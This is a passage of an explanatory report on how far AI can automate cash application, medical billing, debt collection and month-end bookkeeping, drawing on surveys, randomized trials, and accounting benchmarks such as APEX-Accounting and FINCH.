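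Billtrust's rates also didn't improve between 2024 and 2025, although AI models improved a great deal. One likely reason is that remittance advice is sometimes missing, which a better model can't fix. *The Goofus and Gallant of Cash Application* (Unger, 2021) reports on a survey of very large companies by Nacha and the Credit Research Foundation. More than half processed only 0–20% of payments automatically, but some managed 80–100%, well before today's language models. The successful ones steered customers toward bank transfers and got remittance details from their banks in standard formats. (Nacha has an interest in recommending bank transfers.) PYMNTS's *CFOs Shrink Their Bank Dashboards With Self-Reconciling B2B Payments* (2026) describes taking this approach further by moving reconciliation into the payment system itself. Like electronic invoicing, this would reduce clerks' work with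 little or no AI.

### How much time does automating 90% of payments save?

As with the invoices handled by the team of 20 clerks, a few difficult payments can take up much of the time. Suppose a team receives 1,000 payments a month. Of these, 900 are easy and take 3 minutes each, and 100 are exceptions that take 20 minutes each. The easy payments take 2,700 minutes in total, and the exceptions take 2,000. Software that handles every easy payment has a straight-through rate of 90%, but it saves only 57% of the 4,700 minutes.

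Checking and mistakes reduce the saving further, while help with the exceptions increases it:

| What the software does | Staff minutes | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4,700 | – |
| Posts all 900 easy payments correctly, with no checks | 2,000 | 57% |
| The same, but a clerk checks each one for 30 seconds | 2,450 | 48% |
| Posts all 900 unchecked, but 9 are wrong and take an hour each to fix | 2,540 | 46% |
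| Posts all 900 correctly and gathers the documents for exceptions, cutting them to 12 minutes | 1,200 | 74% |

The nine wrong matches correspond to 99% precision, the standard that Czekaj and colleagues set. In this example, dealing with them takes slightly more time than checking all 900 payments would. Each exception the software resolves saves nearly seven times as much time as an easy payment, so once a company has automated the easy ones, it should focus more on how well the software handles exceptions than on raising the match rate by another point.

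Real results look broadly similar. Czekaj and colleagues report that, in early results at the company that adopted the system for sports clubs, it cut the time spent on matching to 25% of what it had been. That is more than the 8% that might be expected to remain when a system finds 92% of matches. SAP's *Reduce accounts receivable matching effort by 71%* also measures labor rather than payments. A company that clears 54% of its payments automatically, as Accenture did, could save 71% of the effort only if the software also made the remaining payments much quicker to process.

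### Medical billing

Many US billing clerks work in health care, where invoices are unusually hard to produce because someone has to translate a doctor's notes into standard codes before an insurer will pay. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes the task for diagnoses as choosing up to 12 correct codes from 72,000. A model can identify the illness correctly and still assign the wrong code. The paper adds a step that looks up the neighboring codes in the official table and checks which one fits. This raised the accuracy score of Claude 3 Haiku, a small and now very old model, by up to 16 points.

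Human medical coders aren't especially accurate either. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) cites studies in which their accuracy ranged from about 50% to nearly 100%, with a median near 80% in some settings. Language models with lookup tools have coded single medical terms almost perfectly, but coding a whole set of notes is harder. Oracle Health already has an AI system in production that chooses billing codes for doctors' visits, according to *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025).

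It also helps to limit what the model decides. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules check whether a bill lists a procedure more times than allowed or combines codes that can't be billed together. The language model judges only whether the notes document what the rule requires. If the system can't get a reliable answer, it labels the case "not evaluable". This sends more cases to a person, but fewer bad bills should reach insurers.

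Insurers may deny even a correctly coded claim. Those selling plans on the federal health insurance exchange denied 19% of in-network claims in 2024, up from a low of 14% in 2018, according to an analysis by the research group KFF reported in Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*. If a clinic's software coded and sent 1,000 claims without human help, its straight-through rate would be 100% on the day it sent them, but at that denial rate 190 would later become exceptions. For each denial, someone has to find the reason and then correct the claim, appeal, bill the patient or give up.

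Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, and appealing a denial can be worthwhile. *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (employercoverage, 2026) reports KFF's finding that exchange insurers denied 18% of standard requests in 2025 but reversed 43% of the denials that were appealed. People probably appeal their stronger cases, so appeals of the other denials might succeed less often. AI can draft an appeal from the patient's records, but the number of appeals needed depends on how many requests the insurer denies.

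### What remains for people

In Activant's survey, receivables teams spend 30% of their time on disputes and deductions (amounts that customers withhold from a payment). Watson and Rowand also asked what causes exceptions, and six causes each received 14% to 20% of the answers. The two conclude that problems arise everywhere, and they favor software that handles many kinds of exception. But random answers would have given each cause about 17%, so the survey is weak evidence about which causes matter most.

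AI already does part of the work on disputed deductions. Forrester's *Top AI Use Cases For Accounts Receivable Automation In 2025* describes software from HighRadius that ranks deductions by how likely they are to be invalid, so staff can pursue the most likely ones first. An AI agent could also gather the evidence. But if the retailer's photographs show five broken chairs and the carrier's driver recorded no damage, a person has to decide whom to believe, and may need to phone the warehouse. According to SAPinsider, a trade publication for SAP's customers, Accenture's staff have moved toward this kind of work since the firm automated more of its matching.

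Unusual contracts need people for a different reason, which is that the wording may not settle the price. A language model can read a clause that promises the customer "the best price offered to any comparable buyer", but the contract may not define which buyers are comparable. The salesperson who negotiated it might know. If the two companies never agreed on a definition, the billing team needs someone to decide.

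Correcting faulty customer data looks easier to automate. Software can find customer records with nearly the same name and address, but it may not be able to determine whether they are duplicates or belong to two branches that pay separately. Merging the records of separate branches would send one branch's invoices to the other. Asking the customer is often the quickest solution, and an AI agent can send that email. This work may therefore shrink considerably, but somebody still has to deal with customers who don't reply or whose answers contradict their contracts.

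Concessions to important customers are the hardest decisions to hand over to AI. If the retailer can't prove that the chairs broke, the chair maker could still accept the $600 deduction because the retailer spends $400,000 a year. A sales manager might know that the retailer is about to choose a new supplier, or that it makes a doubtful claim every quarter. The $5 tolerance in the Celonis example is also a concession, made in advance because a clerk's time costs more than the missing dollar. A company could avoid disputes like the one over the chairs by raising the tolerance to $600, but its customers would soon learn to deduct just under that. Persuading a customer to pay the disputed amount is a separate job, done by collections.

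## Can AI collect overdue money as well as people?

AI is good at deciding which late payers to call and at sending reminders, but it has a worse record at persuading people to pay. In the best published experiment, AI callers collected clearly less than human collectors, and part of the gap lasted at least a year. Those callers followed scripts and date from 2021 and 2022, before language models could hold a phone conversation. Newer AI callers already make large numbers of calls, but nobody seems to have published a randomized trial comparing them with people.

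Collections work includes choosing whom to contact, sending reminders, negotiating, and escalating, which can mean anything from a sterner letter to a lawsuit.

### Choosing whom to contact, and reminding them

A collection team can't call everybody every day, and many late payers will pay without a call. Software can estimate how much money each call would add. Suppose Ann owes $1,000 and has a 90% chance of paying without a call and 92% with one. Bob owes $400, and his chances are 20% and 35%. Calling Ann brings in an extra $20 on average and calling Bob brings in $60, so a collector with time for one call should choose Bob, although he owes less and is less likely to pay. Wang's *Data-driven Consumer Debt Collection via Machine Learning and Approximate Dynamic Programming* extends this to a daily schedule that aims to recover the most money in the long term with a limited number of calls.

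*Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2024) describes a 2020 experiment in which a Dutch collection agency randomly divided 7,839 borrowers into two groups. Collection officers decided whom to call in one group, and an algorithm decided in the other. The same team of people made all the calls. Borrowers in the algorithm's group repaid at a higher rate and received fewer calls. The algorithm relied partly on collectors' notes about borrowers, so its success depended on somebody having talked to them. A company that replaced its callers would need another source of notes, though a language model could probably write them from recordings.

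Reminders are the easiest part of debt collection to automate, and software sent them long before language models existed. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier trial in which automated reminders reduced severe delinquency, and another in which text messages improved repayment only if they named the bank manager who had previously dealt with the borrower.

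### AI callers at a Chinese lender

Choi and colleagues studied a large online consumer lender in China. Most of its customers are under 30, and it charges most of them 24% interest a year. The data cover more than 22 million late debts from April 2021 to late 2022, and the researchers followed each for a year.

The lender's AI callers had a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily tell was not human. The AI confirmed the borrower's name, stated the debt, and usually asked for payment within two hours. It then sorted the borrower's answer into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or denying the debt, and replied accordingly. If the borrower wanted more time, the AI would extend the deadline only to the end of the day. If the borrower yelled or complained about the calls, which fit none of the categories, the AI skipped to its closing words. Human callers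 also had templates but could depart from them, and they earned more if they collected more.

People handled everyone who was late for the first time. From the second time on, the lender's rules allow two comparisons:

- **Small debts.** AI callers permanently kept nearly all debts with up to 300 yuan (about $42) of principal remaining. Slightly larger debts went to people by the sixth day at the latest. Borrowers who owe 295 yuan are probably much like those who owe 305, so a sudden difference in repayment at the threshold is probably due to the callers.
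- **A randomized trial.** The lender set aside a random 10% of larger debts. It gave half of these to people from the start. AI callers took the other half through day 5, and people took over on day 6. Choi and colleagues looked only at borrowers who were late for the second time.

The table shows how much less the lender collected when it used AI, in percentage points of the amount originally overdue. Money that arrives later counts for slightly less.

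| Days late | Small debts: AI permanently | Larger debts: AI through day 5, then people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | – | 12 |
| 10 | – | 2 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

The two columns measure different things. About 80% of the debts just above 300 yuan also started with AI callers, so the small-debt column mostly shows the effect of never handing a debt to a human caller. Its gap narrowed after the first month, possibly because the AI kept calling almost twice a day all year, while human callers called less and less. The gap was also smaller, about 2 points, among borrowers with good credit scores, perhaps because many of them needed only a reminder.

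In the randomized trial, people quickly recovered most of what the AI had failed to collect, but the remaining shortfall of 0.7 points barely changed over 11 months. Borrowers who had heard from the AI first were also more likely to be late again. Among borrowers who had dealt only with people, 60% missed their next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 points higher among those who had started with the AI, and they were still 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth payment.

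Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak start does lasting harm. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend paid 1.5 points less that day, and those assigned to a caller with at most four months' experience paid 1.1 points less. Both differences faded within days, which suggests that the lasting harm is particular to AI calls. But the AI's first-day shortfall was much larger, at 9 points, and a person who performed that badly might do lasting harm too.

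### Why did borrowers pay the AI less?

Collectors try to get borrowers to promise to pay, because people dislike breaking promises. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI than to a person, and 18 points less likely to pay that day. They were no more likely to hang up on the AI in the first ten seconds, but their conversations with it were 31 seconds shorter on average.

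Borrowers who promised a human collector that they would pay were also 20 percentage points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised an AI. The gap is more striking because the AI counted only promises to pay the same day, whereas human collectors also accepted promises to pay the next day. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine carries less moral weight. They also suspect that the AI was worse at holding people's attention and dealing with complicated answers.

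Some of the gap has more ordinary explanations. Human callers phoned each borrower 29% more often than the AI did on the first day of calling, and the shorter wait between their calls could explain about 1.7 points of the 9-point gap. They also called more "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues, which puts social pressure on the borrower. In April 2022 the lender stopped all such calls before day 5. The AI's shortfall through day 4 then fell from 13.3 points to 9.4, so part of the human advantage probably came from embarrassing borrowers in front of people they knew.

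### When is a worse collector still cheaper?

The lender upgraded its AI several times and ran old and new versions side by side. Between the first and fourth versions studied, the amount the AI collected through day 5 rose by 3 points. But the human callers who took over on day 6 collected about 2 points less that day, because the better AI had left them fewer easy cases. Choi and colleagues found no reliable increase in the total. The upgrades therefore seem to have replaced some of the callers' work without making them more productive, and they didn't noticeably reduce the lasting damage.

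An AI that doesn't increase the total collected can still pay for itself by saving wages. In the early days of a debt, fixed salaries cost the lender about 1.16 yuan per minute of conversation. People are expensive for small debts because five minutes cost 5.8 yuan, which is 5.8% of a 100-yuan payment but 0.4% of a 1,500-yuan payment. With salaries subtracted, Choi and colleagues no longer found a statistically significant difference at the 300-yuan threshold after about eight months. For the larger debts, weighted by the amount overdue, starting with AI still left the lender about 0.4 points worse off after a year.

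This calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting, training and managing more than 2,000 callers, and of developing the AI. With a gap of 0.4 points, either could change the answer. The average caller earned around 5,000 yuan (about $700) a month, less than a fifth of the median pay of a US bill collector, so a US company could accept a larger shortfall from AI on a debt of the same size.

### Do language models negotiate better?

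The Chinese experiments can't show how well today's AI callers would do. A language model can answer a complaint that fits none of seven categories, and its voice may be hard to tell from a person's. That should help with complicated conversations, but it might not help with promises to pay if borrowers know, or assume, they are talking to a machine. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may eventually assume every caller is an AI and become less cooperative with human callers too.

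Tests of language models as negotiators have mostly used simulated debtors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, had 14 models negotiate with another model that played the debtor. The collector could waive up to 30% of the debt, ask for 5% to 50% immediately, allow up to 14 days for that first payment, and spread the rest over 3 to 24 months. Two finance professionals did the same task for comparison:

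| Average result | Two professionals | 14 language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the debt recovered | 98.5% | 87% to 96% |
| Days to recover the first quarter | 17 | 21 to 51 |
| Debtor's financial health (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models concede too much, perhaps because they put too much weight on reaching agreement. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, however, recovered almost as much as the professionals but left debtors in much worse financial condition, so it seems to have been poor at judging what each debtor could afford. Adding one AI agent to plan the negotiation and another to check each offer improved the overall score by nearly 10%. A company could also program a minimum acceptable offer, much as a manager limits what a junior collector may concede.

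*Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 real conversations to create more difficult simulated debtors, who are anxious, evasive or wrong about the law. Across the 16 models tested, 86% of negotiations with cooperative debtors ended in agreement, compared with 53% of those with confrontational debtors. Only 6% of the debtors were cooperative, and 38% were confrontational. GPT-4o reached agreement in 89% of cases, but most models stayed below 75%.

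This paper also says that models concede too much, but most of the missing money seems to be lost when talks fail, because each model's collection rate is at most five points below its rate of agreement. GPT-4o also beat several newer models that are stronger at most other tasks, so the test probably doesn't measure general ability. All the models in both papers are more than a year old, and the simulated debtors never had to pay real money. Both papers also have authors at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company with an interest in automating collections.

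Newer systems are already calling real borrowers. Nutun, a South African collections company, uses an AI agent named Zoey. *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month* (Cline, 2026) reports that Zoey made more than 1.8 million calls in May 2026 and collected almost 7 million rand. That is about 4 rand per call, which may still be profitable if each call costs very little. Nutun estimated that on one day in June, Zoey would attempt 90,000 calls and talk for 230 hours. That averages 9 seconds per attempt, so most calls must reach nobody or end almost immediately. These are Nutun's own figures, and without a comparison group they don't show what human collectors would have recovered from the same borrowers, or what the borrowers would have paid without any calls. *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Nutun planned to offer Zoey abroad from November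 and describes it as an addition to its workforce, not a replacement.

Some debtors may prefer a machine. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, found that European consumers felt less stigma dealing with AI than with people and trusted it no less. Stricker founded PAIR Finance, a German company that collects debts with AI. Less stigma is good for debtors, but it may also make them less embarrassed about not paying, which could be the same effect that cost the Chinese lender money.

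### Deciding when to escalate

When a debtor ignores calls, the creditor can report the debt to a credit bureau, hand it to an outside agency or sue, but these steps are expensive. The Chinese lender sent almost all debts to outside agencies after 84 days, and in late 2023 the agencies kept 28.8% of what they collected between days 91 and 180. The lender left some small debts with its AI callers and kept some very large ones for possible lawsuits.

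AI can help decide which collection steps are worth taking. *When Less Is More?* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applied reinforcement learning to detailed records of microloans. In this method, software learns a strategy from the rewards that follow its actions. The lender's collectors usually followed a strict sequence of harsh steps, such as telling borrowers' social contacts about the debt. The best-performing strategy used 60% fewer of these steps and saved most of them for the late stages. The researchers estimated that it would also have recovered more money than common strategies. That estimate comes from past data, and borrowers might behave differently if a lender changed its approach.

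### Invoices between businesses

All the evidence so far comes from consumer debt. If the furniture retailer in the earlier example pays late, the chair maker's collector will probably talk to an accounts payable clerk. The clerk doesn't personally owe the money and may need approval to release a payment, so shame and promises should matter less.

The invoice may also be late for a reason that persuasion can't fix, such as a missing purchase order number or a dispute over broken chairs. PYMNTS's *A December to Remember* (2026) describes AI as shifting business collections from pursuing payments toward finding and removing the causes of delay. An AI agent can email the clerk to ask what is missing, then send it. Language models are better suited to this than to arguing with somebody who can't pay.

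The relationship with the customer matters more between businesses. Suppose the chair maker earns a 10% profit on the retailer's $400,000 of purchases a year. If clumsy AI messages increase the chance of losing the retailer by one percentage point, the expected cost is $400 a year. AI might save 15 minutes of a collector's time, worth about $6 at US median pay. For a customer who spends $500 a year, the same added risk costs 50 cents. So a company has good reason to give its small accounts to AI and leave the large ones to people, much as the Chinese lender did.

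### What US law allows

The main federal law is the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977. It covers debts people take on for personal, family or household purposes, and it mostly applies to agencies that collect for somebody else. It generally doesn't cover a bank that collects its own loans in its own name, or a chair maker that collects an unpaid bill from a retailer. Some states, including California, apply similar rules to original lenders.

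An agency covered by the act may not harass debtors, make false statements or threaten action it doesn't intend to take. These bans apply to AI callers too, so an agency could be liable if its language model invented a lawsuit. The act also bars collectors from discussing a debt with most third parties, which rules out calls to parents and colleagues like those the Chinese lender made.

Under Regulation F, which took effect in November 2021, a collector is presumed to break the law by calling about a debt more than seven times in seven days, or within a week of a conversation about it. The Chinese lender's AI called each borrower about five times on the first day of calling, and its human callers about six times. At either rate, a US agency would reach the limit on the second day, so it couldn't use the low cost of AI calls to call each debtor far more often. The regulation also requires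 collectors to let debtors opt out of emails and texts.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. It applies to lenders as well as collection agencies, and to calls to any mobile phone, including one a payables clerk uses for work. In February 2024 the FCC, which regulates US telecommunications, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Callers who use them therefore need prior consent, with a few exceptions, and must identify who is responsible for the call, according to JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*.

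The FCC has long treated borrowers who give a lender their phone number as having consented to calls about that debt, so the need for consent is less of an obstacle in debt collection than it sounds. Old or wrong numbers are a greater danger. A caller can owe $500 for each unlawful call, so calling 100 wrong numbers in a day could cost $50,000.

There have been several developments since the 2024 ruling:

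- In September 2024 the FCC proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new rules for them, including a duty to disclose the AI. CallSphere, which sells AI phone agents, described the rule as still unsettled in 2026. Disclosure could matter a great deal. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient salespeople, but their success rate fell by 80% if they first disclosed that they were AI.
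- In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the 1991 act. A judge could therefore disagree with the FCC about AI voices.
- In January 2026 the FCC again delayed a rule under which a customer who withdraws consent to one type of call or text withdraws it for every type from that company. Orrick (2026), a law firm, gives the new date as January 31, 2027. Customers can still withdraw consent under the existing rules.
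- In October 2026 the FCC was considering a waiver for political robocalls, according to Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*. The request didn't cover debt collectors.

Legal rules may also limit how freely a language model can talk. In Thailand, a collector must confirm that the debtor is on the line before mentioning the debt, and must then name the creditor and the amount. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, trained a small language model to follow such procedures, including ones it hadn't seen in training. The model chooses what to do next but can speak only sentences from an approved list. This keeps it from inventing threats but also makes it somewhat rigid, like the older scripted callers.

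## Can AI keep the books and account for revenue?

After a company bills a customer and collects the money, it still has to decide when it earned that money and record it so that its accounts agree with each other. AI now handles single bookkeeping entries well, and in a study from October 2026 it easily beat licensed accountants at short, well-defined parts of the month-end close. On longer, messier close work, even the best models usually get something wrong. There is little published evidence on whether AI makes good judgments about revenue, because test designers prefer questions with one right answer.

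### When has a company earned its revenue?

US companies account for revenue under a standard called ASC 606, and companies in most other countries use the nearly identical IFRS 15. Both have five steps. Suppose a company normally charges $1,000 for a year of payroll software and $500 for setup, and a customer buys the two together for $1,200 on October 1.

1. Identify the contract. The customer has signed and will probably pay, so there is one.
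2. Identify the separate promises in it. Setup and software could be two promises or one.
3. Determine the price, which is $1,200.
4. Divide the price between the promises in proportion to what each costs on its own. Setup makes up $500 of the usual $1,500, or a third, so it gets $400 and the software gets $800.
5. Record revenue as the company keeps each promise. It records the $400 when it finishes the setup, and the $800 in equal parts over twelve months.

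If setup isn't a separate promise, there is nothing to divide in step 4, and the company records $100 a month for twelve months. Assuming it finishes the setup in October, the two treatments look like this:

| Revenue recorded | Setup is a separate promise | Setup is not a separate promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October | $466.67 | $100 |
| November and December | $133.33 | $200 |
| January to September | $600 | $900 |
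| Whole contract | $1,200 | $1,200 |

The customer pays the same amount either way, but by December 31 the company has recorded $600 in one case and $300 in the other. A spreadsheet can do this arithmetic, but choosing between the two columns takes judgment. Roughly, setup is separate if the customer could use the software without it or hire somebody else to do it, and if the seller isn't really delivering one combined product. Setup that any payroll consultant could do in a day is probably separate, while setup that requires the seller's engineers to rewrite part of the software before the customer can run payroll probably isn't. Many contracts fall somewhere in between, and a manager who is short of a revenue target in December has a reason to prefer treating setup as separate.

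Step 4 can need judgment too. If the company never sells setup by itself, somebody has to estimate what it would cost. If the estimate were $200 instead of $500, setup would account for only $200 of the price, and revenue by December 31 would be $450.

Companies apply these judgments much more often than they make them. With 2,000 customers on the same terms, a wrong answer would change the year's revenue by $600,000, but an accountant has to settle the question only once. After that, most of the work is reading each contract to check whether a salesperson has changed the usual terms, for example by adding a right to cancel. A language model can do much of that reading. So a company might need far fewer hours of revenue accounting but still depend just as much on the person who sets the policy and the executives who must sign the accounts.

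Tests of AI tend not to measure whether a model can choose an accounting policy. *FinBalance* (2026) gives a model the invoices, contracts and rate sheets of an invented business, along with its opening balances and some irrelevant documents. The model has to write the journal entries, draw up the balance sheet and flag any inconsistency. *FinBalance* fixes the accounting policies in advance so that there is exactly one correct ledger. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of month-end work, also aims for tasks with a single defensible answer. This makes the grading fair, but a model could get a perfect score on either test and still be poor at choosing between two defensible treatments of the same setup fee.

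### Single entries

Most of a bookkeeper's decisions are much smaller, such as whether a $1,300 purchase from an electronics shop is office equipment or a gift to a customer. AI does well at these, but nearly all the figures come from companies that sell accounting software.

DualEntry, one of these companies, has run several rounds of a 101-question test in 2026, with no partial credit. The questions cover classifying transactions, writing journal entries, payables, receivables, bank reconciliation, reporting and the close, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. Claude Opus 4.7 led a spring round with 79.2%, according to DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026). DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026) reports a later round of 42 models, in which Grok 4.5 scored 84.2%, one question ahead of GLM-5.2 and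 Claude Fable 5 at 83.2% each.

Scores varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. ERP News reported that in the April round, models got over 90% on classification and journal entries but did much worse on the month-end close. DualEntry's co-founder, Santiago Nestares, concludes that AI needs controls and validation in the surrounding system. That may well be true, but DualEntry sells accounting software, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

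Digits, which sells an AI-run ledger, had frontier models, its own product and outsourced accountants classify the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers. In *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, Digits reports that the frontier models were more accurate than the outsourced accountants.

The work can also be cheap. In *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, Kurkiewicz (2026) had GLM 5.2 prepare a quarterly sales-tax return for his own firm, a small British seller of bookkeeping software. The model entered 59 transactions in 68 minutes for $2.73, and its figure for the tax due differed from the staff's by 7 pence. An outside accountant typically charges £750 to £2,100 a quarter for this service. However, the staff had also searched mailboxes for missing invoices, asked suppliers for them, and worked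 out anything the documents didn't explain, while the model was given the invoices and notes with those explanations. A net figure can also be nearly right because errors cancel out, though Kurkiewicz scored each transaction separately as well.

### How errors build up over a close

One month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so a mistake can persist for months. Suppose the chair maker pays $12,000 in January for a year of insurance. Its accountants should record the $12,000 as an asset and move $1,000 of it to expenses each month. If an AI agent misreads the policy as lasting ten months, it will move $1,200 each month instead. The asset will be $200 too low at the end of January, $400 too low at the end of February, and $2,000 too low at the end of October, when it reaches zero two months early. The balance will be correct again at the end of December, but the profit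 recorded for each of the twelve months will be wrong.

Other mistakes don't correct themselves. If the agent enters a supplier's bill twice, the company appears to owe too much until somebody notices. If the agent looks at January's entries to decide how to treat February's, it may repeat any mistake in them each month and make it look like an established practice.

In July 2025 the research company Penrose measured this effect with a test called AccountingBench. Models closed the books month by month for one year of data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant (CPA). After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the CPA's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*. Errors then built up over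 the following months. The test covered only one company, and its models are about a year and a half old, so it is now mainly useful as a warning against judging an AI bookkeeper by its first month.

Errors also build up within a single piece of work. In *FINCH* (2025), Dong, Zhang and colleagues put together 172 workflows, mostly from the real spreadsheets and emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A workflow might involve importing figures from one file, correcting a formula in another and drawing a chart. Human graders compared the files before and after, and failed any workflow with a critical error, an omission or an unwanted change. GPT 5.1 Pro, an OpenAI model from late 2025, passed 38.4% overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25%. GPT 5.1 Pro did worse on workflows with more tasks:

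| Tasks in the workflow | Number of workflows | Passed by GPT 5.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37 | 48.6% |
| 2 | 84 | 42.4% |
| 3 | 33 | 33.3% |
| 4 or more | 18 | 5.6% |

The last row represents one success in 18 workflows, most of which also required searching the web, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. The test is also broader than bookkeeping, with many workflows in energy trading and financial modeling and only 10 in payables or receivables.

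Data entry, which people usually expect AI to take over first, was among the hardest kinds of task. Dong and colleagues attribute this to irregular tables and to data that the model had to extract from PDFs or web pages. Column headings can also be misleading. One suggested a daily figure, but the column's formula showed that it dealt with payments 55 days out, and a model that reads only the heading will misuse every number in the column. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, 35% came from misunderstanding or miswriting formulas and 25% from picking up the wrong data.

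### How often does AI get a whole task right?

In July 2026, Benchek and colleagues published the most thorough test so far of AI on the month-end close. It has 160 tasks at ten fictional companies, each shown as it stood at the end of a month. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, wrote the tasks. The AI agent gets a short request, like one a manager might send an accountant, along with accounting software and the company's files. It must work out which files matter and what method to use, and a task requires between seven and eight files on average.

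There are four kinds of task. The last column shows the share of grading criteria met by Claude Fable 5, the best model in July:

| Kind of task | What it involves | Tasks | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconciliation | Comparing two records and explaining or correcting differences | 61 | 59.4% |
| Data entry | Posting transactions, bills and invoices | 26 | 58.6% |
| Variance analysis | Explaining why results differ from the budget or an earlier period | 28 | 56.8% |
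| Schedules and accruals | Spreading costs over months, and recording costs before the bill arrives | 45 | 51.0% |

The insurance payment would belong in the last row. There is no separate row for revenue accounting, although the companies' files include revenue to account for.

The experts wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task. An AI grader applied them, and it agreed with human graders 97% of the time. Each model attempted every task eight times. The main measure, Mean Criteria@3, is the share of criteria met, averaged over three of the eight attempts, so a model gets credit for a partly correct answer. Pass@8 is the share of tasks on which a model met every criterion in at least one of the eight attempts. Pass^8, the strictest measure, is the share on which it met every criterion in all eight.

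| Model | Mean Criteria@3 | Fully correct on one attempt | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

Claude Fable 5 solved only 20% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. If it had the same 9.5% chance on every task, it would have solved about 55%. So it can do a few of the tasks fairly often, and trying again doesn't help much with the rest. On 58% of the tasks, no model fully succeeded in any attempt.

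Benchek and colleagues selected these tasks for difficulty, so the scores don't describe ordinary accounting work. They began with 599 tasks, found that the leading models did consistently well on them, and kept the hardest tasks from the ten hardest companies. People can apparently do these tasks. When independent experts solved 20 of them from scratch, their answers differed from the official ones on only 3 of 276 criteria. Benchek and colleagues ran that check to find faulty answers in the test, so it isn't a fair score for people in general. But it suggests that the Pass^8 of 2.6% reflects a real weakness of the models rather than impossible questions.

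Two companies with commercial interests built the test. Mercor recruits experts to write tasks for AI companies and licenses ready-made task sets, so it benefits when those companies want to improve their models' accounting. Ramp sells Stack, a system of AI agents that accounting firms can use for reconciliations and journal entries (Bacudo, 2026, *Ramp launches AI-native Stack for accountants at firms*). The test builds on an evaluation system that Ramp developed for Stack, according to *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). Low scores for general-purpose models could help Ramp sell a specialized product. But one result goes against that interest, because the average score rose by only 1.2 points when the researchers ran the models in software designed to resemble Ramp's own. They didn't test Stack itself.

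Scores have gone up since July. An intermediate leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* had Claude Opus 5.5 first at 61.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 61.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.9%. In the latest version, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the highest score is 71.5%. But the test now has 100 tasks instead of 160 and averages four attempts instead of three, so some of the increase could come from the change in tasks. Mercor still finds that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

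### Twelve accountants against Claude

On October 1, 2026, Mercor published results that seem to point the other way. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), 12 licensed CPAs with an average of five and a half years' experience did four simplified tasks from the same test. They had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and fill in a table of results. The accountants scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

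Claude cost $0.21 for each criterion it met, and the accountants cost $10.35 at the US median wage, or 49 times as much. Part of that gap comes from the accountants' mistakes, because Mercor divided their pay by the number of criteria they met. If they had met every criterion in the same time, they would have cost about $3.80 per criterion, still 18 times as much as Claude. Neither figure includes the cost of checking the work. At about $40 an hour, an accountant who spent one minute checking each of Claude's results would add $0.67 per criterion, about three times what Claude cost.

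Mercor's own leaderboard gives Claude Opus 5 only 54.5% on the full test. So the same model did the simplified tasks perfectly and missed nearly half of the criteria on the original ones. Several differences explain this:

- **Simplification.** The study used well-defined requests with a table to fill in. In the full test, the agent often has to work out what the problem is before it can solve it.
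- **Length.** Barton describes the study's tasks as medium-length. A longer task gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and more later steps that depend on it.
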